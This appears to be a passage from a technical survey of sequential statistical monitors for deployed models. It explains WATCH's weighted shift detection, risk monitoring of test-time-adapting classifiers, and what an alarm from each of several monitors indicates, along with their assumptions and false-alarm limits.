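One way to detect any change in live inputs is to score how unusual each new case is, for example by the size of the model's error, and rank it among earlier cases. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, then all ranks are equally likely and a bettor can't expect to profit from predicting them. If the bettor's wealth grows, that is evidence that the data have changed. Many changes are harmless, though, and the monitor will also raise an alarm when the model starts to see more of one familiar kind of input.

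*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these alarms by giving the earlier cases different weights. Suppose 100 earlier chatbot responses include five to dangerous prompts, and those five have the highest error scores. A new response to a dangerous prompt ranks just below them. Without weights, it is in the top 5% or 6%, which looks suspicious. If dangerous prompts now make up 20% of traffic, the five earlier ones should count four times as much, and the new response is only in the top 19% to 23%.

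The null hypothesis is then that the inputs have shifted as the weights describe, while the relationship between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same. Dependence between cases is allowed only if the weights account for it correctly. The weights must be estimated, so the false-alarm limit depends on those estimates. The theory also needs a technical condition called bag sufficiency, which Prinster and colleagues added only in a later version of the paper.

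WATCH runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. An alarm there tells the main monitor to start adapting its weights, and it also helps to explain a later alarm. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age:

- If more young adults arrive, the input monitor reacts, the weights adapt and the main monitor stays quiet.
- If much older patients arrive than any in the earlier data, both monitors react, which points to inputs that the model has never learned to handle.
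- If a new strain of bacteria makes children unusually ill, only the main monitor reacts, which points to a changed relationship between age and sepsis.

This worked in simulations averaged over 20 random seeds. In practice, the input monitor might be slow to detect a shift, and an input problem would then look like a changed relationship. If the patients and the disease change together, both monitors can raise alarms, and the pattern no longer identifies the cause. An alarm from the main monitor is evidence that the data no longer fit the assumed shift, but the diagnosis is only an inference from the pattern of alarms.

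#### Monitoring a model that updates itself

In test-time adaptation, a deployed classifier keeps adjusting its parameters to new inputs without seeing the correct answers. This can help when inputs shift, but the model's accuracy can also collapse to near zero without any visible sign. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) monitor the running average error across the whole sequence of adapted models. Their null hypothesis is that this average never exceeds the original model's error on its original data by more than a tolerance.

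If correct labels arrive later, the monitor builds a confidence sequence for the running average of the error and an ordinary confidence interval for the original error. It raises an alarm when the lower end of the confidence sequence exceeds the upper end of the interval by more than the tolerance. The false-alarm probability is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the sequence and the interval. The distribution of inputs may change in any way from one step to the next, but the observations must be independent.

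A running average reacts slowly to late changes. Suppose the original error rate is 10%, the tolerance is two percentage points, and the model's error rate stays at 10% for its first 10,000 inputs. If the rate then jumps to 30%, the running average takes more than 1,100 further inputs to pass 12%. An alarm before then would count as false because the null hypothesis is still true. A CUSUM is better suited to catching such a jump quickly.

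When labels are unavailable, Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty as a substitute for its errors. They measure how often the uncertainty is above a threshold and subtract the rate at which the original model was uncertain but right. The false-alarm guarantee then also requires that the rate of uncertain but correct answers not rise above its original level by more than the rate of confident errors. A shift that makes the model less certain but no less accurate can break this assumption and cause false alarms. Confident errors don't break the assumption, but the monitor can miss them. Schirmer and colleagues reset the threshold after each adaptation using the original labelled data, which may not resemble the new inputs.

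### What an alarm is evidence of

| Monitor | Null hypothesis | Dependence allowed | What an alarm indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentAssay (Bhardwaj) | The pass rate on one scenario is at least θ | None between runs | The agent fails that scenario too often |
| Behaviour audit (Richter and colleagues) | Two versions' scores differ by at most ε | Between the two outputs for a prompt | Behaviour has changed, for better or worse |
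| Anchors (Li) | The judge's average gap to human scores is unchanged | Any in the product's traffic | The judge has changed, and perhaps the product too |
| SOLD (Zhou and colleagues) | Four limits on the change in accuracy | Any between outcomes in the pool | The change in accuracy is above, below or within the tolerance |
| WATCH (Prinster and colleagues) | The data follow the shift that the weights describe | Only what the weights capture | The data have changed in some other way |
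| Adapting models (Schirmer and colleagues) | The running error stays within the tolerance | None between observations, though their distribution may shift | Average error since the start is too high |

An operator can combine these sources to narrow down a cause. Fixed test prompts remove the effect of changes in users, and Li's anchors remove the effect of changes in the product. When a news event brings in more dangerous prompts, the chatbot's harmful rate rises in live traffic but not on random draws from a fixed prompt set. Both rates can rise if the provider makes the model less safe or if the judge becomes stricter, and the operator can use the anchors to detect a stricter judge.

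Like Li's comparison, this one supports a conclusion in only one direction. A higher true rate on the fixed prompts can't come from a change in users, but a steady rate doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, because an update might affect only prompts missing from the set. Each extra monitor also adds to the risk of a false alarm. Three monitors, each with a 5% lifetime limit on the chance of a false alarm, have a combined limit of 15%, and keeping the total at 5% means raising each alarm threshold from 20 to 60.
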